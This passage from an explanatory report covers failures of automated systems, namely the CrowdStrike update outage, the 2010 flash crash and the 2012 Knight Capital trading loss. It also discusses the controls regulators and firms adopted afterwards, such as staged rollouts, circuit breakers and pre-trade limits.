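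Shared faults also undermine backups. If two servers each have an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failure, the chance that both fail together is one in a million. But if both run the same sensor and the risk comes from an update they both install, the chance that both fail is still 1 in 1,000.

Identical copies also make the safety record reassuring, because almost every update works on every machine. Meyers told Congress that CrowdStrike's process had worked for a decade without an incident like this one. The chance of such a fault in any one update must have been far below 1 in 1,000, since at ten updates a day that rate would produce an outage about every 100 days. A long run without trouble is good evidence that failures are rare, but it can't be used to predict how many machines the next one will affect.

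Real systems are rarely either fully independent or fully identical. In July 2024, organizations that also ran Macs or Linux servers kept those machines.

### Staged rollout

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added the missing checks to both the sensor and the validator. It also began testing every new rule before release and hired two outside firms to review its code. Those changes make a similar fault less likely. The company now uses staged rollout for detection rules as well as code, which limits the damage when a fault gets through.

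In a staged rollout, the vendor first sends an update to a small test group, known as a canary, then waits and collects data on crashes, false alarms and slow performance. If nothing looks wrong, the vendor sends the update to a larger group, or ring, and waits again. Otherwise, it withdraws the update. In the example of 1,000 identical copies, a first group of ten would reduce the worst case from 1,000 crashes to ten, as long as the fault appeared before the next stage began.

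The July fault would almost certainly have appeared in time. It crashed machines as soon as they handled a named-pipe event, and CrowdStrike withdrew the update after only 78 minutes even though it went out worldwide at once. The vendor has to watch for machines that stop reporting, since a crashed computer may be unable to send a report.

Staging protects much less against faults that take a long time to appear. The mismatch between 20 and 21 inputs had gone through a staged rollout in February, as part of version 7.11. No machine crashed at any stage because no rule yet used the twenty-first field.

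CrowdStrike also gave customers control over when and where they receive new rules. They can choose to be among the first to get an update or schedule it for later, according to The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024). A hospital could put new rules on a few office computers before its emergency department gets them. But if every customer waited, nobody would find the faults, so CrowdStrike still needs volunteers or its own test machines.

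### The case for speed and kernel access

However, while an update moves through the rings, the last customers to receive it lack its protection. Attacks like those on the "sshole" flaw begin within hours, so a rollout that took several days could leave many customers exposed. Microsoft has also been trying to deliver protection faster. Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026) reports that in late May 2026 the company began separating updates for its own sensor from the monthly Windows updates.

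But some updates are less urgent than others. The July rules were meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, and CrowdStrike has not described any emergency that required them everywhere at once. A delay of a few hours would probably have harmed customers very little.

CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* makes the company's fullest argument for kernel access. Malware that loads at startup can tamper with the system before ordinary programs are running. Some ransomware can encrypt files in ways visible only as low-level memory operations, which are almost impossible to pass to a program outside the kernel. CrowdStrike also supported versions of Windows as old as Windows 7, which lacked newer protections for security programs. Moving a program out of the kernel does not by itself make it reliable, since some bugs in ordinary services can also crash a machine.

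These are good reasons to keep some code in the kernel, but weaker reasons to interpret frequently changing rule files there. Microsoft recommended a small kernel component that collects data and blocks threats, while ordinary programs that can crash and restart handle updates and read content. This is close to OpenSSH's privilege separation. At the hearing, Representative Laurel Lee asked Meyers whether the kernel was the only option. He replied that it was the most effective one under the current Windows design, and the industry standard.

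Neither company is a neutral judge. CrowdStrike was defending its own product, and Microsoft sells a competing one, which also uses kernel drivers.

### Moving security products out of the kernel

Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (June 2025) announced that selected security companies would get a private preview in July of a new Windows platform that would let their products run outside the kernel, as ordinary applications do. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft also required companies in its security partner program to release updates gradually, to one group of devices after another, and to monitor the results. This extended staged rollout to CrowdStrike's competitors, whose customers faced the same kind of risk.

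The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, as Microsoft's *What's next* announced. Windows now notifies a security product about activity involving files, processes and system settings, and the product can have Windows block it. If a product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup, Windows has mechanisms to recover.

Adoption has only begun. Sophos and Bitdefender planned to release their first products for the platform by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike planned to add support to Falcon in the first quarter of 2027. Microsoft Defender was due to support it in the same quarter, but only as a preview. Alex Ionescu, CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer, described the platform as a way to "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection, so Falcon will probably keep a kernel driver for now.

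## The flash crash of 2010: when trading algorithms reacted to each other

Unlike copies of Falcon, trading algorithms react to one another, because each one's orders change the prices and volumes that the others use as input. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The program that investigators blamed most had followed its instructions exactly, and they found no evidence of hacking or a mistyped order.

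### How programs came to do most of the trading

When Congress ordered a national market for shares in 1975, people on exchange floors did most of the trading. Four months before the crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, described how far this had changed in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010). The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) kept a mainly manual floor until October 2006. In January 2005 it still handled 79.1% of the trading in the shares it listed, and took an average of 10.1 seconds to fill a small order. By October 2009 it filled such orders in 0.7 seconds, but faster rivals had cut its share of that trading to 25.1%.

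Until 2005, regulation protected floor traders by barring fast electronic markets from trading at a worse price than a floor trader was quoting, so computers sometimes had to wait for people. The SEC ended this protection for manual quotes that year, and a slow exchange could then lose the order to a faster one.

Exchanges also competed for automated traders. Many paid a small rebate to anyone whose waiting order was filled, and charged the other side a fee of up to 0.3 cents a share. They rented out space beside their machines, some of which responded in under a millisecond. A slow trading firm would keep offering prices that its competitors already knew were out of date, so it had to automate or give up that kind of trading.

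Firms that trade on their own account in this way, very fast and very often, became known as high-frequency traders. A speaker at an SEC roundtable in June 2010 said that some estimates put their share of all share trading at half or more. They were also prominent in futures, contracts whose value follows something else, such as a share index. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) found that 16 high-frequency accounts did 34% of the trading in the main US share-index future in the three days before the crash.

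Automated trading kept growing after the crash. *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019) found that automated systems of all kinds accounted for 71.6% of trading in share-index futures from late 2014 to late 2016 and 73.7% over the next two years. In metals futures, the figure rose from 54.1% to 67.6%. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithms had made shares easier to trade in normal conditions, but that some kinds may make a crisis worse.

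### An order with no price limit

The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. The most detailed official account is a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of the report's summary.

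By 2:30 p.m., worries about Greek government debt had pushed the Dow Jones index of leading shares down about 2.5%. The value of standing orders to buy E-Minis had also fallen, from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. This was more than all the standing buy orders combined. The report did not name the seller, but CNNMoney noted that the press had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas firm, which said it had not intended to disrupt the market.

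The program sold contracts at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. Such rules are meant to keep a large order from swamping the market, since the program sells less when little is trading. But the company had set no minimum price or time. When it sold a similar amount earlier, it used some manual trading and several algorithms that accounted for price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole order took about 20 minutes.

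High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. They built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to their usual maximum, and sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. The price fell 3% in those four minutes. With few other buyers, the fast traders began reselling contracts to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The staffs called this a "hot-potato" effect. Standing buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, and the price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

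### The feedback in small numbers

Resale matters because the selling program counted every trade as volume, including trades in contracts it had just sold. Suppose everybody else trades 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the original sale. If the program sells *S* contracts this minute, total volume is 10,000 + *mS*, and the next minute it sells 9% of that, or 900 + 0.09*mS*.

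| Contracts sold by the program | *m* = 1 (no resale) | *m* = 5 | *m* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Minute 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 1,872 |
| Minute 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 2,922 |
| Minute 4 | 989 | 1,569 | 4,056 |
| Minute 5 | 989 | 1,606 | 5,280 |
| Time to sell 75,000 | 76 minutes | 47 minutes | 11 minutes |

If traders rarely resell the contracts, the selling rate soon levels off. Once each contract changes hands more than about 11 times (1 divided by 0.09), the program sells faster every minute until it runs out of contracts. The formula does not include the price, so a price collapse would not slow the program down.

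In the real market, other people also traded more as prices fell. Kirilenko and colleagues found that volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day. Whatever the reason for the increase, a program that sells a fixed 9% of volume will sell nearly eight times as fast.

A simple limit checked before each trade would have broken the loop. With a cap of 1,000 contracts a minute, the order in the example would take 76 minutes in all three columns.

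### Five seconds in Chicago, and the trouble in shares

The fall in the E-Mini ended at 2:45:28, when an automatic control at the CME paused trading for five seconds. According to CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the control pauses trading when the next batch of stop-loss orders would carry the price outside a set range, which for the E-Mini was six index points. Many investors leave these orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

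When trading resumed, buyers came back and the price rose, even though the mutual fund company's program was still selling. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes afterwards, more than twice as fast. So heavy selling sank the price only when hardly anyone was willing to buy and hold.

Individual shares were still in trouble. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell them had automatic stops that paused their trading when prices moved too far. The fall in the E-Mini had set off many of these stops at about the same time. Staff then had to work out whether their data were wrong and how much they might already have lost. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms left the market altogether. Others went back to trading by hand, but could follow only some of their usual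 shares because volume had risen almost tenfold.

During the crash, some shares were left with no real buyers. Market makers, firms that must quote prices at all times, often met that duty with "stub quotes", placeholder offers at absurd prices that nobody was supposed to accept. Orders to sell at any price were now filled at those prices. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46 p.m., one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50, according to a report quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. However, over 98% of the shares traded in the 20 minutes after 2:40 stayed within 10% of their earlier price.

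Each firm's automatic stop was a sensible precaution and probably saved some of them a lot of money, but every firm that stopped trading left the others with one fewer buyer. Least privilege would not have helped much either, because the selling program had permission to sell all 75,000 contracts it sold, and the other firms had every right to stop trading.

### The argument over causes

Kirilenko and colleagues did the work as CFTC employees or contractors, which gave them unusual access to data showing which account made each trade. High-frequency traders' holdings rarely went above 4,000 contracts on the four days studied, and their trading did not change significantly as prices fell. The paper concludes that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. They quickly took the last few contracts available at a price just before it moved, which left slower traders with worse prices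 and made it more costly for ordinary market makers to stay in the market.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "cause". The steady pattern, which Kirilenko and colleagues also reported in the published version, is good evidence that the fast traders did not start the fall. It doesn't rule out that they contributed to it, because their habit of holding very little and selling quickly, which is harmless when there are plenty of other buyers, does harm when there are none. The data are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check the figures. The official report also drew partly on an early version of this paper, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than if two separate teams had reached the same view.

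The CME's operator rejected the focus on one seller. A blog post, *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010), quotes its reply that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, and less than 9% of volume while the order was running. The company had an interest in defending its market, and volume is a poor measure because the same contract could be counted many times. Purchases by investors who were buying to hold are a better comparison. In the 13 minutes before the pause, investors running down a position sold over 80,000 contracts net, while those building one up bought only about 50,000. The program sold 35,000, more than the difference. Still, other sellers accounted for more than half of the 80,000, and the preliminary report noted that traders had carried out hedges of similar size before.

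In 2015 the US government charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Prosecutors and the CFTC alleged that his large sell orders had contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea did not establish how much he had moved the market that afternoon. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

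Aldrich and colleagues think he probably moved it very little. They examined all the E-Mini orders at the ten best prices on each side, to the millisecond, and found that sell orders built up in the hour before the crash. But these orders were well away from the current price, and on the days the researchers tested, such distant orders had almost no effect on the price changes that followed. The researchers could not rule out that some algorithms withdrew because they detected those orders, since firms do not publish their algorithms.

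Aldrich and colleagues also questioned whether the five-second pause fully explained the recovery. As the crash developed, reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 reached the public data feed later and later. The recovery began soon after the delay reached 90 seconds and the feed started to label those reports as late. Perhaps traders came back because they could trust their data again. The researchers called this idea preliminary, and the official report did not identify data delays as the main factor.

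The best-supported explanation is still that a large order, placed without regard to price, hit a nervous market with few buyers. Aldrich and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from order data that earlier studies had not used in such detail. They also looked at 9 August 2011, when markets were under similar strain and the CME handled even more messages, but no crash followed, so heavy automated traffic was evidently not enough by itself to cause one.

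### Halting one share, or the whole market

The United States already had circuit breakers for the whole stock market in 2010, but the crash did not trigger them. The lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the Dow fell slightly less than that.

In June 2010 the SEC approved a circuit breaker for individual shares, at first only those in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, every US exchange stopped trading it for five minutes. A common rule mattered because NYSE had slowed trading in some shares on 6 May while other exchanges carried on. Some people suspected that the slowdown had only sent orders to places with even fewer buyers, though others thought it had helped.

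This breaker acted only after a bad trade had happened. From 2013, exchanges replaced it with limit up-limit down, which blocks such trades before they happen. It takes a share's average price over the previous five minutes and sets a band around it, usually 5% either way for large companies. For a share averaging $40, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Under this rule Accenture could not have dropped straight to one cent, but it could still have fallen a long way in steps, because the band moves with the average.

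Regulators also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market and based them on the S&P 500, a broader index than the Dow. Trading in all shares now stops for 15 minutes if the index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% rule would have halted trading on 6 May 2010, and *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a post by the US stock exchange IEX, describes a consensus that a halt that day would have been better than none.

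These halts can take effect before anyone identifies the program at fault, which is a considerable advantage given that experts were still arguing about the 6 May crash six years later. Separate rules make each broker responsible for checking its own orders.

### August 2015: halts that got in the way

On the morning of 24 August 2015, share prices opened sharply lower and limit up-limit down rules halted trading 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these halts were in 327 exchange-traded products. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and themselves trade on an exchange. The other 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

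A fund like this normally trades close to the value of its basket because professional traders keep the two in line. If the fund gets too cheap, they buy it and sell the shares in the basket. A halt in either the fund or the shares can stop them, because they need to know what the shares are worth and be able to sell them. Some traders then stay away, the fund gets cheaper still, and its price hits the edge of the band again. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reported that SEC Chair Mary Jo White said some funds had traded far below the value of their holdings.

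One large fund of Nasdaq shares swung wildly even though all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time, so halts were not the only problem. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports that the SEC's analysis attributed the problems partly to orders to sell at any price and to the rules of NYSE Arca, the exchange that lists most of these funds. According to InvestmentNews, one investor with stop-loss orders meant to limit losses to 15% lost about 30% before getting out. By midday most prices had recovered.

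Part of the weakness was how trading restarted. If trading in a fund resumes before enough buyers have returned, the next few trades can set off another halt. Exchanges later changed their rules to extend a halt and widen the range of permitted prices until waiting orders can be matched.

### March 2020: halts during a real decline

The market-wide circuit breaker had stopped trading only once before 2020, in 1997. It did so four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as COVID-19 spread. Each halt came after the S&P 500 had fallen 7% and lasted 15 minutes. According to Westlaw Journal's *2020 Hindsight* (2020), prices rose slightly after the halt on the first three days and then fell further, and on 18 March the index closed more than 5% down.

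In 2010 no news justified the fall, so prices could recover within minutes. In March 2020 investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less, and a 15-minute trading halt could not change that. The halts could still help by giving people time to read the news, check their systems and find money to buy with.

Research on whether market-wide trading halts calm markets is mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after trading resumed and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume also rose, and buyers returned to the shares that had fallen most. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, from the exchanges' own trade group, the World Federation of Exchanges, was more positive. It reported that, on average, selling pressure eased and returns became steadier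 after the halts. Both studies covered only four halts, all from the same crisis, and nobody knows how those days would have gone without them.

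## Knight Capital, 2012: 45 minutes of unintended trading

Circuit breakers respond to prices and don't check whether a broker meant to send its orders, so US regulators made brokers responsible for that check under a rule that took effect in 2011. The rule was in force on 1 August 2012, when the trading firm Knight Capital traded 397 million shares in about 45 minutes, almost all of them by mistake, and lost more than $460 million.

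Most of the detail comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, but press reports from August 2012 agree with them on the main sequence of events.

### Parent orders and child orders

Knight was a market maker that also filled orders for online brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E-Trade, whose customers were mostly small investors. In 2011 and 2012 it handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. Some orders went to an automatic router called SMARS, which sent them to the exchanges and alone accounted for 1% or more of US share trading.

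The router received "parent" orders, such as an instruction to buy 1,000 shares. A single exchange might not have that many on offer at a good price, so the router sent smaller "child" orders, perhaps 300 shares to one exchange and 200 to another, and kept sending them until it had bought all 1,000. Nobody approved each child order, so the router needed an accurate count of the shares it had already bought.

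### Nine years of unused code

One of the router's older functions was called Power Peg. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on the servers, where an incoming order could still activate it. Power Peg originally had a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code to use it for another application, which left Power Peg with no working way to stop. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the change, presumably because no one expected to run it again.

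On 3 July 2012, the SEC approved a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The program opened four weeks later, on 1 August, and brokers had to absorb it alongside many other changes. Fortune's *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (2012) counted 35 changes to the exchange's trading rules by early August.

Knight wrote new router code for the program. The code marked eligible orders with a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. Knight reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg and meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that "yes" would start only the new function.

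This was safe only if the change reached every server before the flag came back into use. Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July, and a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed that the missed server still had Power Peg instead of the new code.

The staged installation probably didn't reveal the problem because orders for the new program did not arrive until the program opened. CrowdStrike's error with the twenty-first input went undetected through a staged rollout for a similar reason.

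By then Power Peg had served no purpose for nine years, but it could still trade because it was on a server connected to the exchanges and a flag could start it. Like the unused powers of the backup account described earlier, this access caused no trouble that anyone would notice. Deleting the code in 2003 would have removed the danger. Firms often put off deleting old code because doing so can break something else, and the risk grows if other programs start to use parts of it, as one of Knight's did in 2005.

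### The morning of 1 August

At about 8:01 a.m. an internal system began sending automatic emails to a group of Knight staff. The emails mentioned the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled", referring to a function retired in 2003. Orders for trading before the market opened had triggered them, and the system had sent 97 by the opening at 9:30. Anyone who read one and knew the router's history might well have wondered why a retired function was producing errors, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

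When the market opened, seven of the servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for each parent order. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it did not pass this to the router.

The defective code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order. Knight said none of its customers had lost money. The surplus trades belonged to Knight, which ended up with about $3.5 billion of unintended holdings in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back.

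Trading on this scale moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight did more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Wizzard Software, for example, had closed at $3.50 the night before and rose above $14 (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*). Knight's losses appeared to come from driving prices up as it bought and then having to sell the same shares for less (Popper, 2012, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*).

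People outside the firm noticed the problem quickly. The exchange first called Knight at about 9:35, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). The report's unnamed sources said the exchange had to call several times before it decided to shut the firm off. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced found in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that the surge in volume did not peak until 9:58. Gulf News' *Knight Group trading loss linked to old software* reports that, according to two people briefed on the matter, one reason for the delay was that staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause.

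Knight's technology staff searched for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This restored the previous version, which included Power Peg, while orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes". Those seven servers began to behave like the eighth, and the problem got worse. A rollback is normally a sensible response to a bad update, but this one would have been safe only if staff had also stopped the flagged orders, and they did not yet know that the flag mattered.

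### The Market Access Rule

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC said it was particularly concerned about "naked" access, in which a broker let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name with no checks. The rule also covered brokers trading with their own money, and the SEC gave the example of a faulty algorithm that could enter $720 million of orders in two minutes. Brokers had to comply with some parts from July 2011 and with the rest by the end of November.

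The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to set a credit limit for each customer and a capital threshold for the whole firm, and to reject any order that would exceed either. The broker must also reject orders that have an implausible price or size or that look like duplicates. These are pre-action limits because they block an order before it reaches the market.

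Brokers had to measure their exposure by the orders they had entered rather than by completed trades. Some commenters wanted to count only completed trades, since traders using certain strategies place many orders and expect very few to be filled. The SEC answered that exposure could build up too quickly to wait for trades to complete, but it let brokers discount orders unlikely to be filled.

The rule also requires a broker to keep a written description of its controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply. Some firms asked to let another officer sign, but the SEC refused because it wanted the most senior management to be responsible.

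The rule set no specific limits. It required controls to be "reasonably designed", and the SEC wrote that many brokers' existing controls might already satisfy much of what it required. This flexibility was fair to firms with very different businesses, but it may also have encouraged some to start by listing the controls they already had.

### What Knight had on paper

Knight's compliance department began its assessment before the first deadline and concluded that the firm satisfied the rule. The SEC found that the department had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each one worked as intended. It had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

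| Required by the rule | What Knight had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reject orders above a capital threshold | Position limits for some trading groups and accounts | A firm-wide threshold that could block orders |
| Reject erroneous or duplicate orders | Checks before orders reached the router, and a cap on their price | Adequate checks on what the router sent out |
| Keep a written description of controls | A document, revised several times | Two trading desks, one of them until July 2012 |
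| Review the controls regularly | Written procedures and periodic reviews | Any review of router faults, code installation or unused code |
| Certification by the chief executive | A certificate signed in March 2012 | A statement that the controls complied |

Some of these controls did not cover the part of the system that failed. The price cap, for example, blocked orders priced more than 9.5% away from the best market price at the time the parent order arrived. It did not apply to orders that Knight received before the market opened for use in the opening auction, which included the 212 orders.

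The certificate stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply, which is a weaker claim than that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive, Thomas Joyce, believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees who had signed supporting statements with a similar error believed the same. Better wording would not have helped much, because the reviews behind these statements had never established whether the firm could stop its own orders.

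Knight had also had a warning in October 2011. After a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems, one of its trading desks kept using the test data to quote prices on Monday. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight limited the desk's system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a list. These repairs were sensible, but Knight did not check whether its other systems could send bad orders for other reasons.

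### A monitor that could not stop an order

When Knight's systems could not match a trade to the unfilled part of a parent order, they placed it in a holding account called the 33 Account. The surplus trades on 1 August went there. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but no automatic control enforced it. The firm's unwanted positions that morning came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

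Senior staff saw large positions building up in the 33 Account at the market open. They were using PMON, a program that showed positions after trades had taken place. It could not block orders and did not send automatic alerts about the firm's exposure. It didn't display limits either, so a viewer had to know the account's $2 million limit to recognize that the account had passed it. PMON also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its reports that morning were inaccurate. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from.

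Even with a perfect display, someone would have had to decide what to do, and Knight had no procedure for such incidents. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without it, the decision is harder than it looks in hindsight. Disconnecting the router would have immediately interrupted genuine customer orders on the day a new program was opening, and the employees responsible did not yet know what was wrong or how much it was costing. They understandably kept looking for the cause. A rule agreed in advance, such as disconnecting whenever an account is far over its limit and nobody can explain why, would have let them stop the trading before looking for the cause.

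Other firms had ways to halt unintended trading. Traders told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that a kill switch was normal in their business, and one called a 30-minute delay "shocking". Knight automatically shut down certain strategies in one of its trading groups when losses passed a limit, but it had no similar control for the router.

### Penalty, rescue and merger

Knight's shares lost three quarters of their value in two days. Within a week, a group of investors put in $400 million in exchange for stock they could convert into 73% of the company, as Wagner reported. One of the investors, the trading firm Getco, merged with Knight's parent company in July 2013 to form KCG Holdings.

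Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million. Knight Capital Group (2012) later reported $457.6 million in trading losses, or $461.1 million with related costs. Its total loss to shareholders for the quarter, $764.3 million, was larger than the cost of the faulty trades because it also included write-downs and an accounting charge for the rescue.

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so it can have added little to the firm's incentive to avoid a repeat. The settlement also imposed a more demanding requirement, that Knight hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software, how its routers and capital thresholds worked, and how it responded to incidents. The consultant then had to certify that Knight had made the agreed changes,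 and later check that they were working. Knight had already commissioned a review from IBM and reorganized its risk management by October 2012, according to WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results*.

### Was it a coding error?

WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?* reported that Joyce called the cause "a big bug". Knight blamed the installation of trading software in its quarterly filing, quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012). Some coverage of the settlement still used the phrase "software glitch", including the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), which also mentioned the missing safeguards.

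Knight's loss that day was partly due to mistakes in deployment and coding, and would not have happened without them. If the technician had copied the new code to the eighth server, Knight would have handled the 212 orders correctly, and Power Peg would have been permanently removed from the router. Moving the counter in 2005 was also a coding error.

But they do not explain why the loss was so large. A check comparing the router's child orders with the parent orders could have caught the problem almost immediately, since a request for 1,000 shares should never lead to purchases of 100,000. A firm-wide position threshold would not have needed information about individual orders. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a threshold of $200 million would have stopped the router in under a minute and a half. It might have taken somewhat longer because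 trading was slower in the first few minutes, but the loss would still have been a small fraction of $460 million.

The SEC also listed steps that could have prevented the incident, including a second check of the installation, a retest of Power Peg in 2005, and a procedure for acting on the emails. All three depend on someone looking in the right place for a particular fault. For a program as fast as the router, a threshold is more valuable because it covers faults nobody has thought of.

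The SEC's view deserves some caution because the agency was enforcing a rule about controls, and missing controls are easy to identify after a disaster. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note to clients, pointed out that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule. SEC staff published their interpretation, *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), almost two years after the incident. Knight could reasonably have been unsure how to set its thresholds or detect duplicate orders. But the rule plainly required a broker to reject orders that exceeded its thresholds, and a monitor that only displayed completed trades could not do that.

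Other firms may also have lacked such a limit, but at Knight the link between its absence and the loss is unusually direct. Every unwanted trade began as an order from the router, and a working limit there would have blocked nearly all of those orders.

An automatic limit set too low would have cut off Knight's legitimate trading on busy days, and the flash crash had shown the danger of many firms' automatic stops taking effect together. Limiting only the router would have reduced that risk, because stopping it would have removed about 1% of US share trading from the market, compared with 10% if all of Knight had stopped.

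## Citigroup, 2022: warnings that a trader could override

The US Market Access Rule covers the orders a broker sends to the market. The European Union also regulates how firms test and supervise their trading algorithms, under Article 17 of MiFID II, a law on financial markets that took effect in January 2018. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU, and they were in force on 2 May 2022, when a trader at Citigroup's London investment firm meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion.

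### What the European rules require

Article 17 states the general duties, and a technical standard called RTS 6 supplies the detail. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) lists the main requirements in its *Final Notice* (2024), its decision to fine Citigroup. A firm must fully test a trading system before using it, and a designated senior manager must approve the launch. The firm must have a kill switch that immediately cancels all unfilled orders. Every year it must assess its compliance and write a report on the results.

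ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, explains the more technical requirements. A firm must limit the price, value and volume of its orders, the number of messages its systems send, and how often a strategy can repeat automatically. The trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team must both watch the trading as it happens. The firm must also test whether its systems could handle twice their peak volume from the previous six months.

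RTS 6 specifies the kinds of limit but, like the US rule, leaves the levels to each firm.

### The American plan for futures

In December 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation AT (for automated trading), a set of rules for US futures that resembled the European ones. According to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the rules would have required the trading firm, its broker and the exchange to check each order. Some trading firms that held no customers' money would have had to register with the agency and hand over their source code on request, without a subpoena.

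According to S&P Global, critics including energy companies said thousands of firms would have to register. The CFTC reduced the three levels of checks to two in 2016, but firms still found the plan too detailed and expensive. In 2020 the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw it. That December they voted 4–1 for a much shorter replacement, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's note *CFTC Electronic Trading Rules* (2020). The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) require exchanges to tell the agency about any serious incident and to have reasonable rules and order checks to prevent disruption.

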